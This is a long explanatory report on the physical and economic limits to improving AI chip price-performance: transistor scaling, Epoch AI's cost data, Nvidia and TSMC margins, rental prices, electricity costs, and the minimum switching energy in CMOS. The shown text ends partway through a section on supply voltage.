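# Physical limits and the remaining headroom in the price-performance of AI chips

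## What price-performance means for AI chips and how fast it has improved

The price-performance of an AI chip is the computing speed that one dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. The usual unit is peak operations per second per dollar of chip price. Price-performance rises when engineers make a faster chip for the same money or when a seller cuts the price of an existing chip. Headroom is the factor by which price-performance, or a quantity that affects it such as the energy per operation, could still improve before reaching a stated limit.

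Price-performance matters because spending has driven most of the recent growth in AI, and spending cannot grow at its present pace forever. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute (the total amount of arithmetic) behind frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020. The cost of training them has grown by a factor of 3.5 per year. Cheaper computation roughly accounts for the difference: performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 per year since 2023, and 3.5 times 1.49 is about 5.2. If budgets stopped growing but hardware kept improving at that rate, the same annual spending would buy 49% more computation each year, and about 54 times as much after ten years.

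### Transistors, accelerators and number formats

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. Chip makers print billions of them onto a piece of silicon and wire them into circuits that store bits and do arithmetic. Nearly all digital chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, which loses its switching energy as heat at each operation.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Nodes are named with labels such as N3 or N2, or with a length in nanometres, but the name no longer gives a physical size. This was already true in the 2000s. On the "65 nm" node, the gate of a transistor (the part that turns it on and off) could be as short as 25 nanometres, while the spacing between two printed lines could exceed 130 nanometres.

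Accelerators are chips built for AI arithmetic. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as hardware for games. The core of AI work is multiplying matrices (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*), which suits a chip with many arithmetic units working in parallel. A general-purpose processor (CPU) has to run less predictable programs, so much of its area goes to circuits that control which instructions run next. John Hennessy, a computer architect at Stanford, compared the two kinds of chip in slides from January 2026. Control circuits take up 30% of the core of an Intel Skylake CPU and arithmetic takes up 21%. On the second version of Google's accelerator, the TPU, control takes up 2% and arithmetic 39%.

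Nvidia went further in this direction in 2017 with Tensor Cores, units that do only matrix arithmetic. A first-generation Tensor Core could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in one clock cycle, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps. Together with the hardware support for 16-bit numbers that Nvidia had introduced a year earlier, Tensor Cores raised 16-bit speed by roughly an order of magnitude, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

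The "16-bit" here is a number format, the way a chip stores a number. FP16 takes 16 bits, FP8 takes 8 and FP4 takes 4. Shorter formats are less precise but need less storage and circuitry. Epoch AI notes in its database of more than 180 accelerators that AI developers have moved toward shorter formats over time. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the operations per second, so a quoted speed means little without the format.

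### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

For decades, computing got cheaper mainly because transistors got smaller. Two regularities describe how, and people often run them together.

Moore's law began as a claim about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) observed that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, until defects become so common that the cost per component rises again. The number of components that minimized the cost per component was about 50 in 1965. Moore estimated that this number had doubled roughly every year and extrapolated to 65,000 by 1975, with the cost per component falling to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, the version most people now mean. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the law's origin, credits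 Carver Mead with the name and describes the forecast as a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the industry treated it as a schedule to meet.

Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and his co-authors worked out in 1974, describes what happens when a transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink by the same factor, *k*. The current also falls by *k*, and since power is voltage times current, each transistor's power falls by a factor of *k*². Its area falls by *k*² too, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same, even though the chip now holds *k*² times as many transistors and each one switches faster. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), Moore's law depended on this rule because adding transistors would otherwise have eventually melted the chip.

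Dennard scaling failed first, around 2006. The rule did not account for the current that leaks through a transistor when it is off, or for the threshold voltage needed to turn it on. Designers could not keep lowering the voltage, because a lower threshold means more leakage. Once the voltage stopped falling, packing in smaller and faster transistors made chips hotter. Clock speeds stalled near 4 gigahertz, and *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) links this "power wall" to Intel's decision in 2004 to cancel two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk. Programs that run on a single processor core were affected most. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2018) reports that performance grew by 60% a year in the 1980s, but that single-core performance improved by only 3% in the year before the paper was written.

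Moore's law has weakened more gradually, and the date depends on which version of the law is meant. In his slides, Hennessy dates the end of both regularities to about 2012 and notes that the time between process nodes keeps growing. The best recent evidence on transistor counts is in *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026). Koomey, who has built a database of processors with colleagues at MIT, plotted the number of transistors on CPUs from 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles every two years. He concluded that the law is "definitely slowing", though counts may still be rising. The plot covers only CPUs, and transistors per chip depend on chip size as well as transistor size.

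The trend in cost, Moore's original subject, may be worse. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, argues that the cost of a given area of finished silicon now rises faster than the number of transistors that fit on it. If he is right, each new node makes transistors slightly more expensive. Hutcheson is an industry analyst who championed the law for more than 40 years, which gives his conclusion some weight, though others in the industry may count costs differently.

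AI chips have nonetheless improved faster than Moore's law. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. (For the oldest chips, which had no 16-bit hardware, they used 32-bit speed.) Smaller transistors account for only part of this speedup. Nvidia also added Tensor Cores, made its chips about as large as the manufacturing equipment allows, and later began joining two pieces of silicon into one GPU. The best GPU of 2007 drew 171 watts, and the best of 2025 draws 1,100. Launch prices of the best GPUs rose 22.7% a year. A faster chip doesn't necessarily make computation cheaper if it is also larger, uses more power and costs more, so speed has to be compared with price.

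### Epoch AI's price-performance series

The most complete series comes from Epoch AI, which estimated how much computing speed buyers got for their money in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The group first gives each chip a score, its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores the same as one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations, so a manufacturer gains nothing on this measure by merely halving the length of the numbers. Then, for each quarter:

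price-performance = (sum over all chips of score × units sold) ÷ (sum over all chips of price × units sold)

The series covers 24 chips, with prices in constant late-2025 dollars. Because the formula pools all spending, each chip is weighted by its share of that spending, so a very good chip that few people buy barely changes the average.

By this measure, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. An exponential fit to the twelve quarters gives growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years.

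The growth was uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance rose by only 6% a year, while buyers spent most of their money on one product line, Nvidia's H100 and H200. Price-performance then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. According to Epoch AI, Blackwell chips accounted for about a fifth of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and nearly four-fifths a year later.

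| Chip | Performance per dollar, end of 2025 (H100 = 1) | Spending in the quarter (billions of 2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| H100/H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 1.76 | 15.51 |
| GB300 (Blackwell) | 2.33 | 32.03 |
| Trainium2 (Amazon) | 4.38 | 1.34 |
| TPU v6e (Google) | 5.88 | 1.63 |
| All others | 2.42 | 9.00 |

Three years of data that include one big change of chip generation are weak evidence for a trend, and the first and last quarters alone imply growth closer to 40% a year than 49%. But a longer comparison supports the 49% estimate. Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much, in constant dollars, as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. Epoch AI puts the gain in performance per dollar at about 37 times, or about 49% a year over nine years.

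Del Sozzo and colleagues used a different method, counting each GPU once at its launch price instead of weighting by sales, and measuring performance at 16 bits throughout. They found that performance per dollar rose by 40.8% a year over 18 years, before adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI's comparable figure is 45%. The two estimates differ by about four percentage points despite using different chips, periods and weights, although both rely on manufacturers' specifications and overlapping price data. Both are well below the rates that Nvidia's admirers quote as "Huang's law", which compare older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that this change of format nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

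Multiplying by the bit width only partly solves the format problem. Nvidia's B300 does about 4,500 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 14,000 trillion in FP4, more than three times as many rather than the expected two. Its score is therefore 56% higher at 4 bits than at 8, but only work that tolerates 4-bit numbers benefits.

### What peak figures leave out

A chip's peak speed is the speed it would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle. Real programs run slower, by an amount that depends on the software, the AI model, and the network connecting the chips. Some specifications also assume that at least two of every four numbers are zero, so the chip can skip the zeros. This assumption doubles the peak speed, and using it would have raised Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate of growth in performance per dollar from 40.8% to 49.7% a year.

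Memory is the most serious omission. An arithmetic unit has to wait if its data has not arrived, and memory bandwidth, the amount of data per second that moves between memory and the arithmetic units, has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar rose by 7.8% a year. Over a decade, that is a factor of about 2, compared with about 30 for 16-bit arithmetic. The smaller factor better reflects the improvement for tasks that spend their time waiting for data.

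The price estimates also have limitations. Epoch AI counts the accelerator card or module but leaves out the rest of the server, the building and the electricity. It assigns each chip one representative price, although large customers may pay less than small ones. It counts chips when they are sold, which can be some time before anyone switches them on.

### Three meanings of headroom

Claims about how far chips can still improve often differ because they refer to different limits. The Landauer limit, which is set by physics, is the least heat released when one bit is erased. It is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, and today's chips use far more energy than this. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the best systems as approaching a floor of around 10^-13 joules per operation. That floor is an estimate for one technology, CMOS, and one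 operation involves many bits, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. The easy shrinking of transistors can therefore have stalled while physics still leaves "plenty of room for improvement", as MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026) reports.

Headroom can also mean the distance to what manufacturers plan to build. This distance is usually much shorter, and the plans include dates. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) covers the plans of Imec, a Belgian research centre that develops chip technology with the large manufacturers. The 0.3 nanometres in the last node's name is smaller than the repeating unit of a silicon crystal (0.54 nanometres), so it cannot be the size of anything on the chip. The planned dates can slip, and improvement may continue after the roadmap ends.

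The third distance is to a lower price for the same hardware. Epoch AI's estimate of the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar spent on H100s bought about 25% more performance in 2025 than in 2023. The gap between Google's TPU v6e and Nvidia's GB300 in the table also partly reflects pricing, since Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300 at a sale price that includes Nvidia's profit margin. Competition could close some of that gap without better engineering, but only until prices approach the cost of making the chips.

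## What an AI chip costs to make, buy and run

Parts accounted for about 27 cents of each dollar spent on AI chips in 2025, including less than 4 cents for the silicon that does the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about $52 billion of parts for their AI chips that year, and the purchases in its price-performance series add up to about $196 billion.

The parts fall into four groups: logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging, and small items such as the circuit board and power delivery. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the arithmetic circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer and cuts it into rectangular logic dies. HBM is working memory stacked in layers beside the logic dies. Packaging joins the dies and the memory on a shared base with very fine wiring. One foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company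 (TSMC), makes the logic dies for all four designers and controls nearly all of the world's capacity for this kind of packaging.

| Part | Spending in 2025 (billions of dollars) | Share of parts spending, last quarter of 2025 | Cents per dollar of 2025 chip purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 31.5 | 63% | 16.1 |
| Packaging | 8.3 | 15% | 4.2 |
| Logic dies | 7.0 | 13% | 3.6 |
| Other parts | 5.3 | 9% | 2.7 |
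| All parts | 52.1 | 100% | 26.6 |

Parts prices are mostly private, so these shares are uncertain, but memory is clearly the largest. Even when Epoch AI sets the price of memory at the bottom of its range and every other price at the top, memory makes up 54% of the total. Memory's share was 52% in early 2024 and has grown since, because newer chips carry more memory (288 gigabytes on Nvidia's B300, against 80 on the H100) and memory makers cannot keep up with demand.

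The two datasets cover different sets of chips. The parts data cover four designers and count a part when it goes into production, so they include unsold chips. Nvidia alone held roughly 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, containing about $2.4 billion of parts. The purchase data count only chips that were sold, and they also include the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon. Counting the unsold chips overstates parts' share of the price, while including the Chinese chips in only the purchase data understates it. Neither effect is big enough to make the 4 cents a large part of the dollar.

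### Where the rest of the dollar goes

Nvidia's chips made up about 79% of the 2025 purchases, so most of the remaining 73 cents went to Nvidia. For the B200, a chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates $2,900 for memory, $1,100 for packaging and less than 15% of the total for the logic dies. Epoch AI puts the gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, at about 80%, which implies a price of around $32,000. Margins may be higher on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Parts for an H200 cost about $3,480, and Epoch AI prices the H100 and H200, taken together, at $26,000 per chip for 2025, which would give a margin of 87%. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gave a similar figure of more than 85% for the H100.

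Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, which is lower than these chip-level estimates. One likely reason is that Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems, which Epoch AI expects to carry lower margins than the chips themselves. About 25 cents of each dollar of revenue went to production and 8 cents to operating expenses, including research, which left 67 cents of operating profit. Nvidia forecasts a slightly lower gross margin of 71 to 72% for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

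### The cost of a transistor

A foundry charges by the wafer. For the chip's designer, then:

cost per working transistor = wafer price ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × transistors per die)

A new process node puts more transistors on each die, but it also raises the price of the wafer and, at first, usually lowers the yield (the share of dies that work). The cost per transistor falls only if the gain in density outweighs both.

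The B200, for example, has two logic dies of about 800 square millimetres each, and roughly 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer. Epoch AI assumes a wafer price of $17,000 and a yield of around 60%, which gives 36 good dies at about $470 each, or $940 for the pair. The pair holds 208 billion transistors, so a billion transistors cost about $4.50. That cost would be $6.80 at a yield of 40% and $3.90 at 70%, the two ends of Epoch AI's range.

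The B200 uses a version of N5, a node that is now two generations old. Whether transistors have become cheaper since then depends on wafer prices, which TSMC does not publish. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) summarizes two press reports that roughly agree on the price of a wafer at N2, the newest node in mass production, but disagree on the price at N3. EE Times put an N3 wafer at around $20,000 and reported a rumor that N2 would cost at least 50% more, which is $30,000 or above. Investor.com's sources put N3 at $25,000 to $27,000 and N2 at roughly $30,000, a difference of only 10 to 20%.

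N2 fits about 15% more transistors into the same area than N3, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*. At equal yields, a wafer that costs 50% more would raise the cost per transistor by 30% (1.50 ÷ 1.15 = 1.30). A wafer that costs 10 to 20% more would change it by at most about 4%.

To check the N3 price, we can use Epoch AI's list of TSMC's quarterly revenue from N3 wafers in 2025 and SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers TSMC shipped. Dividing revenue by shipments gives an average of $20,800 to $22,700 per wafer, closer to the EE Times figure. If an N2 wafer costs $30,000, transistors on N2 would cost 15 to 25% more than those on N3 did in 2025. But the average doesn't show differences between customers, and TSMC has since raised its N3 prices.

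A later report, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Suspends New 3nm Kick-offs, Steers Customers to 2nm* (2026), cites industry sources who put N2 wafers below the rumored $30,000. They also say the cost per die stays competitive because N2 needs few extra exposures to extreme ultraviolet light, the most expensive printing step. These claims may be partly a sales pitch, since TSMC had sold out its N3 capacity at the time and wanted customers to move to N2. None of the reports describes a fall in cost close to what a new node used to bring.

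Bajarin (2026), a technology analyst, expects the cost to rise further. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, he estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 on N5 and will cost about $11 on A16, the node that follows N2. He attributes much of the increase to equipment. The equipment to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for N5 and will cost an estimated $28 to $30 billion for N2 and A16, partly because the new transistor design makes many older machines obsolete. His $5.40 for N5 is close to the $4.50 from the B200 example and well inside that example's range. The $11 for A16 is much less certain. Bajarin himself gives a range from the high single digits to the low teens, and he is more confident in the increase than in the exact figure. His model is also proprietary, and only paying subscribers can see its details.

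People disagree about when the cost per transistor stopped falling. Chip engineers commonly claim that it stopped at the 28-nanometre node, in the early 2010s. Bajarin says the cost had been roughly flat for some time, with small improvements at each step, and began rising only at N2. Uncertain wafer prices make this hard to settle even for recent nodes. If an N5 wafer costs $17,500 and an N3 wafer $20,000, the N3 wafer has to hold 14% more working transistors to match N5's cost per transistor. If the N3 wafer costs $25,000 to $27,000, it has to hold 43 to 54% more.

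A higher cost per transistor has a limited effect on the price-performance of AI chips. Doubling the cost of the B200's logic dies would add about $940, or 15%, to its production cost of $6,400. Newer transistors also use less energy and can switch faster, so the cost per operation can fall even as the cost per transistor rises. If transistor costs started falling again, AI chips would not get much cheaper, because logic dies make up so little of the price. Even if the logic dies had been free in 2025, buyers would have saved less than 4% unless Nvidia had also given up its markup on them.

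### What TSMC charges and what it spends

The figures above treat the wafer price as a cost, which it is for Nvidia, but the price includes a large profit for TSMC. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张雅琦 (Zhang Yaqi) of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, so production cost on average about a third of what customers paid. If that average applies to AI chips, TSMC spends little more than 1 cent making the logic dies for each dollar of AI chips sold.

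A rising price per transistor is therefore weak evidence that the technology is getting more expensive. TSMC's accounts contain some better evidence. Its margin fell by 1.3 percentage points from the previous quarter, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to growing shipments of N2 chips. N2 made up 8% of wafer revenue, its first sizeable contribution. If nothing else changed, the margin on N2 wafers was only about 50%, so a $30,000 wafer cost around $15,000 to make. This is a rough inference from one quarter, and the cost should fall as production matures.

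Scarcity also raises prices. In 2025 the four AI designers used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity but about 90% of the world's HBM, and Epoch AI considered packaging and memory the likely bottlenecks. Logic was less of a constraint because Apple and other customers used most of the capacity. By January 2026 N3 was fully booked. According to Wccftech, TSMC told customers to expect price increases for four years in a row, starting in 2026. TSMC reportedly plans to raise prices on advanced nodes by 5 to 10% in 2027. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) adds that customers who want more capacity for AI and similar chips than they first ordered will pay another 10 to 15%. TSMC is also reportedly asking for cash when an order exceeds the customer's credit limit.

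More competition between foundries would lower prices without any change in the technology, but TSMC faces little at present. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*, TSMC has limited competition from Samsung on N3 and N5 and none from Intel, and is expected to be in an even stronger position on N2. Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, aims to undercut the established companies at 2 nanometres. But *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices* (Wang, 2026) reports that AI demand has given Samsung more power over prices too.

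### How chips could get cheaper without a new node

If transistors stopped shrinking, chip makers could still reduce costs, partly by saving on factories. Equipment dominates the early cost of a wafer at a new node, but a foundry pays for it only once. Spread over five years of full production, Bajarin's $16 billion for N5 comes to about $5,300 per wafer, compared with $9,300 to $10,000 for N2. A foundry that has paid off an N5 factory could cut the price of a $17,500 wafer by 30% and still make the same profit. In a long stall, foundries would no longer have to replace their equipment every few years to keep up with the next node.

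So far customers have seen little of this. TSMC raised its prices for N5 and even for the older N7 in 2026, and TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* reports that old nodes will get more expensive again in 2027. The research firm TrendForce expects the sharpest increases on 8-inch wafers, an older, smaller size, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). Many of TSMC's older production lines were underused as recently as October 2025. Idle lines raise the cost of each wafer, because fixed costs are spread over fewer wafers, but they also give a foundry a reason to offer discounts, which it doesn't have when its order books are full.

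Better yields would cut costs more in packaging than in logic. If 90% of the B200's logic dies worked instead of 60%, each chip would cost about $310 less. A failed package is more expensive than a failed die because the memory attached to it is lost too. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages work. At 65%, the dies and memory lost in failed packages add about $2,060 to the cost of each good chip, and at 95% they add about $200, a difference of more than a quarter of the $6,400 production cost. Epoch AI believes these yields improved during 2025, so buyers can't count on the whole saving in future.

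Cutting Nvidia's profit would save much more. If the company charged only enough to cover production and its present operating expenses, its prices would fall to about a third of their current level. At the recent rate of 49% a year, price-performance takes two years and nine months to improve that much. Competition may bring about part of this fall, since Google and its partner Broadcom have begun to sell TPUs to outside customers. But those customers will have to pay Google's margin as well, so TPUs will probably save them less than Epoch AI's figures suggest. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026 without any fall in its gross margin, so competition had not yet forced the company to lower its prices much.

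The last possibility is to keep chips longer. A $26,000 chip costs $5,200 a year over five years and $3,250 a year over eight. Price-performance stays the same, but each dollar buys 60% more computation over the life of the chip. Fast progress is the main reason to replace working hardware early, so chips would stay useful for longer if progress stalled. Combined with the threefold fall in Nvidia's prices, eight years of use would lower the hardware cost of a calculation by a factor of 4.8, although each of these improvements can happen only once.

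### Rental prices

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour instead of buying them, and rents show what a chip of a given age is still worth. The H100 first shipped in 2022 and was still valuable four years later. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Renting out an H100 at $2.74 for every hour of the year would bring in $24,000, nearly as much as Epoch AI's 2025 figure for its purchase price. However, the rent also has to cover the rest of the server, the network, the building and idle time.

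Rents for newer chips are much higher. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied prices of $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300 in late November. A B200 rented at that price for a full year would earn about $83,000, or about 2.6 times the chip's estimated price. Implied prices are not transaction prices, so they are only roughly comparable with the H100 index. But rents this far above the cost of the hardware suggest a shortage. They also mean that a developer who rents may get little of the price-performance improvement calculated from purchase prices.

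High rents give owners a reason to keep old chips running. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its own electricity costs up to 7 cents an hour. The rent could fall by 97% and still cover that. But where a data center cannot get more power, a newer chip could earn more from the power an H100 uses. At these rents, an H100 earns about $4 an hour per kilowatt, and a 1,100-watt B300 earns about $10. Owners short of power may therefore scrap H100s that still make money.

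### Electricity as a price floor

Electricity is a small part of the cost today, but it limits how much lower chip prices can reduce the cost of computation. At 700 watts, an H100 uses 30,660 kilowatt-hours in five years of constant operation, which costs about $3,070 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip costs $26,000, bringing the total to about $29,070. If the chip were free but no more efficient, the owner would still pay the $3,070, so computation would be only about 9.5 times cheaper.

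The cost of electricity limits the savings from lower chip prices well before chips are free. If an H200 sold for $3,480, the cost of its parts, it would cost little more than the electricity it uses. If chip prices fell tenfold, the combined cost of the chip and its electricity would fall by a factor of only 5.1.

The floor on the total cost depends on the price of electricity, how much power the chip draws and how long it is used. With electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, free hardware would cut the total by a factor of 18, and at 15 cents by 6.7. Chips rarely draw their maximum power all the time, which lowers the electricity bill. Electricity makes up more of the total the longer a chip is used, because the owner buys the chip once but pays for power every year. Over ten years at 10 cents, free hardware would cut the total by a factor of only 5.2.

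Cooling and buildings raise the minimum cost of running a chip. If cooling and losses in power delivery add 30% to the electricity bill, it comes to about $3,990. If a data center costs $10 million per megawatt of chip power and lasts 20 years, the H100's share of the building is $7,000, of which $1,750 covers the five years. These assumptions are round numbers for illustration, and the estimates leave out interest, land, staff and the rest of the server.

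| Price of the chip | Total cost falls by (electricity only) | Total cost falls by (with cooling and building) |
|---|---|---|
| One third of today's | 2.5 times | 2.2 times |
| One tenth of today's | 5.1 times | 3.8 times |
| Free | 9.5 times | 5.5 times |

With these additions, free chips would make computation only 5.5 times cheaper. The size of the cooling system and the building's power supply depends mainly on how many watts the chips draw, not on what they cost. To lower the cost of computation further, a data center would need cheaper power and construction, or chips that use less energy per operation.

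## The minimum energy of a calculation in a digital chip

At full speed, an H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules (7 × 10^-13 joules) for each 16-bit operation. The minimum possible energy depends on how much transistors need to switch reliably and how much it takes to charge the wires between them. Energy efficiency could improve roughly 200-fold, according to the most detailed estimate for ordinary digital chips. Other estimates range from tenfold to more than a millionfold, mainly because they make different assumptions about wires and how close a chip can come to physical limits.

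### The Landauer limit

Erasing a bit means resetting it to a known value, such as 0, whatever it was before. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this always releases heat.

The reason is easiest to see with a box that contains a single molecule. Let the molecule stand for a 0 when it is in the left half of the box and for a 1 when it is in the right half. To reset the bit to 0, push in a piston from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in. The pressure of a one-molecule gas is kT divided by the volume, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). Adding up pressure times change in volume, from the full box down to half of it, gives the work:

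work = kT × ln(full volume ÷ half volume) = kT ln 2

The temperature has not changed, so the molecule has the same average energy as before, and all the work leaves the box as heat. This heat is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, and 3.6 × 10^-21 joules at 100 °C, about as hot as a chip gets.

*Limits on fundamental limits to computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that an experiment confirmed the limit in 2012. The limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so reversible logic, which destroys none, could in principle use less energy.

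### Why reliable switching takes more

A transistor at the Landauer limit would be useless, because random thermal motion would keep flipping it. An energy barrier holds the transistor in its state, and the chance that heat carries an electron over a barrier of height E is about e^(-E/kT). For a barrier of kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, the chance is one half. A barrier *n* times as high fails with probability 2^-n, which is 1 in 1,024 at ten times the limit and about 1 in 10^30 at a hundred times.

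An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at up to 1.83 billion clock cycles per second. If heat has one chance per cycle to flip each transistor, there are 1.5 × 10^20 chances for an error every second. Limiting errors to one per second then requires an energy barrier of 67 times the Landauer limit, and limiting them to one per year requires 92 times. An AI model can tolerate a few wrong digits, but a flipped bit in a control circuit can crash the program. Estimates of the minimum switching energy therefore usually start at 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit.

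Real gates (small circuits of a few transistors) use much more energy than the Landauer limit. The conference slides *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) put the energy used by the smallest gate on a recent process at about 5 × 10^-18 joules, or 1,700 times the limit.

### A model of transistors and wires

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations per joule a CMOS chip could do if its designers optimized it for nothing but energy. They assumed 4-bit operations, because shorter numbers take less energy and they wanted an upper limit. Their model adds two terms:

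transistor energy = energy per switch × switches per operation

wire energy = capacitance per metre × length × number of wires × voltage²

Capacitance is the charge that a wire takes up per volt. Charging a wire turns half of (capacitance × voltage²) into heat and discharging it turns the other half into heat, so the full amount counts. Each quantity in the model has a range:

| Quantity | Range | Geometric centre |
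|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | 1.7 × 10^-19 joules |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads | 6.3 × 10^-11 farads |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 49 nanometres |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.245 volts |

Earlier studies put the minimum energy per switch between about 3 × 10^-20 and 6 × 10^-19 joules. Ho and colleagues based their range on these studies but raised the upper end to be safe.

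The estimate of the number of switches starts from a published design of a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates (6 transistors each), 8 full adders (28 each) and 4 half adders (12 each). These add up to 368 transistors, rounded down to 300 because designers can usually merge some of the parts. The lower end of the estimate is 30, because only about 10% of the transistors in a chip switch in a typical cycle. The upper end assumes that nearly all of them switch and that control circuits and other overhead multiply the total by ten.

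An overhead of ten is realistic for today's hardware. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 49,000 transistors per operation, or ten times the roughly 4,800 in a bare 16-bit multiplier. The number of wires has the same range because each switching transistor has to charge at least one wire.

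Capacitance per metre has hardly changed since at least 2007, because it depends much more on a wire's shape than on its size. Making wires thinner raises their resistance, which slows the signal. Replacing the insulation between them could reduce capacitance by at most a factor of four, and the best insulators are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. Spreading the wires out would make signals travel further, and even light covers only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100. The range runs from today's value at the upper end to a tenfold improvement at the lower end, which Ho and colleagues describe as optimistic.

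The length of the wires depends on how closely the transistors sit. From the power draw of an H100, Ho and colleagues inferred that each switching transistor charges about 240 nanometres of wire. This figure is rough because it attributes all of the chip's 700 watts, including the power used by its memory, to wires. That length is about five times the gate pitch (the distance from one transistor's gate to the next) on a 3-nanometre process, and they assumed that this ratio will hold. In the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecast, the gate pitch shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, which gives the upper end of 190 nanometres. For the lower end, they assumed transistors 2.5 nanometres wide, with gates about as short as the repeating unit of a silicon crystal.

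### Why the voltage cannot fall much further

Voltage matters most in the wire formula because it is squared. Today's chips run at roughly 0.7 volts, and halving that would cut the energy of every wire by a factor of four. The obstacle is leakage. Even when a transistor is off, some electrons have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier. Lowering the gate voltage by 60 millivolts reduces this leakage tenfold at best. That figure is (kT/q) ln 10 at room temperature, where q is the charge of an electron, so better manufacturing cannot lower it for an ordinary transistor.

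The supply voltage therefore limits the ratio between the current through a transistor when it is on and the current when it is off. At 0.2 volts the ratio can be at most about 2,000, and at 0.1 volts about 50. In theory logic can still work at 36 millivolts, where the ratio is 4, but Ho and colleagues argue that the circuits needed to correct the errors would cancel the energy savings.

The practical minimum voltage is higher because gates switch more slowly at low voltage. Below a certain point, the extra energy lost to leakage while each gate switches outweighs the energy saved on wires. A 2005 study by Zhai and colleagues found that a 16-bit multiplier uses the least energy at around 0.2 volts. Other researchers think practical chips need 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keeps leakage low and 0.3 drives enough current. Ho and colleagues set the lower end of their range at 0.1 volts, to include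 the multiplier result but exclude 36 millivolts, and took the upper end of 0.6 volts from the IRDS.

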